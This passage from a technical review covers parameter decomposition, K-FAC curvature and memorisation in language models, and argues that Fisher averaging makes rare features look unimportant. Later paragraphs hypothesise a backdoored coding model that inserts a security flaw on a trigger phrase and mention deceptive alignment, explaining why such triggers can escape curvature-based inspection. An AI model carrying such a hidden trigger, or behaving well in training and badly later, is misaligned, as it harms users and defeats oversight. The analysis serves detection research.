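Several of the same researchers then tried to split a network's weights into parts that it uses on different inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue along one direction in parameter space. Moving the weights along that direction changes the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact. Their method looks for parts that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed on any one input. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but each part took up as much memory as the whole network, and the method often needed extensive tuning.

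Averaging over all inputs hides which inputs use a given direction. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, therefore work with each input's gradient separately. They look for a set of parameter directions, only a few of which are needed to reconstruct any one input's gradient. In a toy network that stores five features in two neurons, they found five directions that matched the features almost perfectly, although the reconstruction error was 19%.

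Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the approach cheaper by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each part reads the activity along the direction v_c and writes the result along u_c. A small additional network predicts each part's causal importance g, from 0 to 1, for each input. During training, the method multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, so a part with g = 1 stays intact and one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount. The method penalises any change this causes in the output. Another penalty pushes g down, so a part should keep a high g only if the output depends on it.

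*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a new version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD also searches for the multipliers that do the most damage. It found 9,972 parts in use, of which the model needed an average of 205, or about 2%, at each position in a text. This suggests that Premise 1 holds better for single inputs than for the whole dataset, since the model uses few parts at a time but thousands overall.

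The parts describe the model imperfectly:

| Version of the model | Average loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All parts kept | 2.72 |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Unimportant parts removed | 2.94 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after only about 12% of its training. Multipliers chosen to do damage are also much worse than random ones. After 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Some combinations of parts that seem unimportant can therefore ruin the output, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such combinations would not be desirable.

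It is unclear how well the approach works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that a weight matrix can usually be split in many ways, much as a layer's activity can. Their method ties each part to a feature in the model's activity. To compare it with VPD, they gave a language model four texts on which a part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. When the parts came from Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, it succeeded 62% of the time with their parts and 20% of the time with VPD's, which is no better than guessing. However, they ran both methods on a single weight matrix, while VPD's developers had split nearly the whole model.

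Some models may be easier to interpret than others. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for short descriptions of the inputs on which removing a single weight changes the model's predictions. In transformers whose weights are mostly zero, 12% to 31% of the weights had a description that also held on new text, more than in ordinary transformers.

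These methods share the idea that many parameter changes have little effect, but they do not rank parts by average stiffness. Where they succeed, they support measuring importance separately for each input, which gives a different quantity from a Fisher eigenvalue.

### Shared computation and memorised detail

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested average curvature more directly in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They asked whether stiff directions carry computation used for many inputs and sloppy directions hold memorised detail.

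A memorised example can be very sensitive to a parameter direction that looks sloppy on average. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 examples, and the loss on each has a curvature of 100 along its own direction, which doesn't affect the other examples. Another direction has a curvature of 1 on every example. Averaged over all 1,000 examples, the curvature is 0.1 along each example's own direction and 1 along the shared direction.

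The full Fisher matrix of a large model is too big to compute, so the team used an approximation called K-FAC. For one weight matrix, let a be the activity that enters it and g the gradient of the loss at its output. Then

F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G is the average of ggᵀ and A is the average of aaᵀ

The Kronecker product ⊗ pairs every eigenvector u of G with every eigenvector v of A. Each pair gives a weight component uvᵀ, whose approximate Fisher eigenvalue is the product of the two eigenvalues. A component is therefore stiff if it reads from a direction with a lot of activity and writes to one that strongly affects the loss.

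Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens to estimate these matrices for OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. At one layer, memorised passages activated the sloppiest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the stiffest tenth 26% more strongly than memorised passages.

They then edited three layers, keeping the stiffest components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleting the rest. They compared this with two other edits. One deleted the components with the smallest singular values, which measure a component's size without using any data. The other, BalancedSubnet, used examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

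| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Sloppy components deleted | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Deleting sloppy components removed most of the memorised text, including quotations not used to design the edit. But deleting small singular values worked about as well, so this result is weak evidence that curvature itself matters. Choosing which layers to edit also required examples of memorised text.

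The advantage of curvature was clearer in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. Deleting sloppy components reduced false labels on these pictures from 82% to 3.5% and raised correct labels from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Deleting small singular values suppressed the false labels equally well, but recovered the correct label for only 58.9% of these pictures and raised accuracy on new pictures only to 67.8%.

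In the language model, deleting sloppy components affected some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The errors in mathematics could be very specific. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

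Stiff directions therefore carried much of the shared computation, but sloppy ones held more than memorised text. Arithmetic depended heavily on sloppy directions, and it is a general skill unless the model had memorised the sums. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that these directions could contain precise mechanisms that the model uses only occasionally. Their experiment compared large groups of directions, so it does not show which feature any single direction corresponds to.

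### Rare features can look unimportant

The averaging that makes memorised detail look sloppy does the same to any rare feature. A feature's Fisher information F is its frequency p times its average squared sensitivity s when active. Consider two features:

| Feature | p | s | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rare | 0.000001 | 100 | 0.0001 |

The rare feature looks 5,000 times less important, yet it can determine the output whenever it is active. A squared sensitivity of 100 means that the log-probabilities change at a rate of about 10 as one adjusts the feature's strength. If that rate held all the way to zero, switching the feature off would change some probabilities by a factor of about 22,000.

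Suppose the rare feature makes a coding model insert a security flaw whenever a request contains a certain phrase. In a billion requests, the model would do this about 1,000 times. A researcher who simplified the model by discarding its sloppy directions could easily remove the cause of the flaw. The rare feature could also be a safeguard, such as one that makes the model refuse an unusual but dangerous request. The same simplification might delete that safeguard.

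Very rare features may be missing from a sample entirely. In a sample of 20 million tokens, a feature that is active on one token in a million should appear about 20 times. A feature that is active on one token in a billion has a 98% chance of never appearing. If it never appears, its measured Fisher information will be exactly zero.

Merullo and colleagues' results on factual knowledge are relevant here, although they did not test behaviour that matters for safety. After the edit, accuracy on the least common type of fact, such as who runs a company, fell by 78% relative to the original model. Accuracy on the most common types, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few percentage points. The averaging argument predicts larger losses for rarer types of fact, and the results approximately followed that order.

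Fisher information can understate a feature's importance even on the inputs where it is active. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of refusing a request without a feature, and the feature adds 7 to the log-odds of refusing, which raises the chance to 99.9%. Scaling the feature up or down slightly hardly changes a probability so close to 1, so the Fisher information for the scaling factor is only about 0.04. Parameter decomposition is less prone to this error because it tests what happens when a part of the network is scaled all the way to zero.

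### Choosing which inputs to measure

Stiffness depends on which inputs are averaged over, even when the weights stay the same. If half of the requests in a test set contained the trigger phrase, the rare feature would contribute 0.5 × 100 = 50. It would then look 100 times more important than the common feature, if the common one were still active on half of the inputs.

Researchers could therefore address the problem of rare features by measuring stiffness on chosen inputs, such as dangerous requests. This is sensible when they know which kind of behaviour worries them, but it helps much less with a hidden trigger, because nobody knows which inputs to include. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, stresses that two models can behave identically on the training data and differently once people use them. His example is deceptive alignment, in which a model acts as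 its developers want during training and misbehaves later. The Fisher matrix on ordinary inputs may not reveal such a difference. Choosing special inputs also weakens the hope of ranking features from the training data alone.

Another reply relies on weight decay. Weights with no effect on the training data might still affect the output on unfamiliar inputs. In their 2024 paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues answer that weight decay pushes such weights towards zero, so the network learns to ignore directions of activity that never occurred in training. This is reasonable for those directions, but it does not cover rare features, because weights that reduce the loss on a few examples can survive the decay.

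Researchers could also stop averaging and rank each direction by its largest effect on any single input. This would put the rare feature near the top, but it could promote noise. In Wentworth's trial with handwritten digits, a few awkward examples dominated the results even with averaging, and ranking by the largest effect would give them more influence. Curvature can also be a poor guide to individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, in models that generate images, the curvature of the loss with respect to the input can mark when during training a model has begun to memorise, but does not reflect how often the model copies a particular picture.

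Parameter decomposition rates a part's importance on each input separately, so a part that matters on only one input in a million can still have an importance of 1 on that input. But Bushnaq and colleagues counted a part of their language model as in use only if its average importance was above one in a million. A part that was fully important at only one position in two million would have missed this cutoff. They could lower the cutoff, but the data would still have to include the rare input for the method to find the part.
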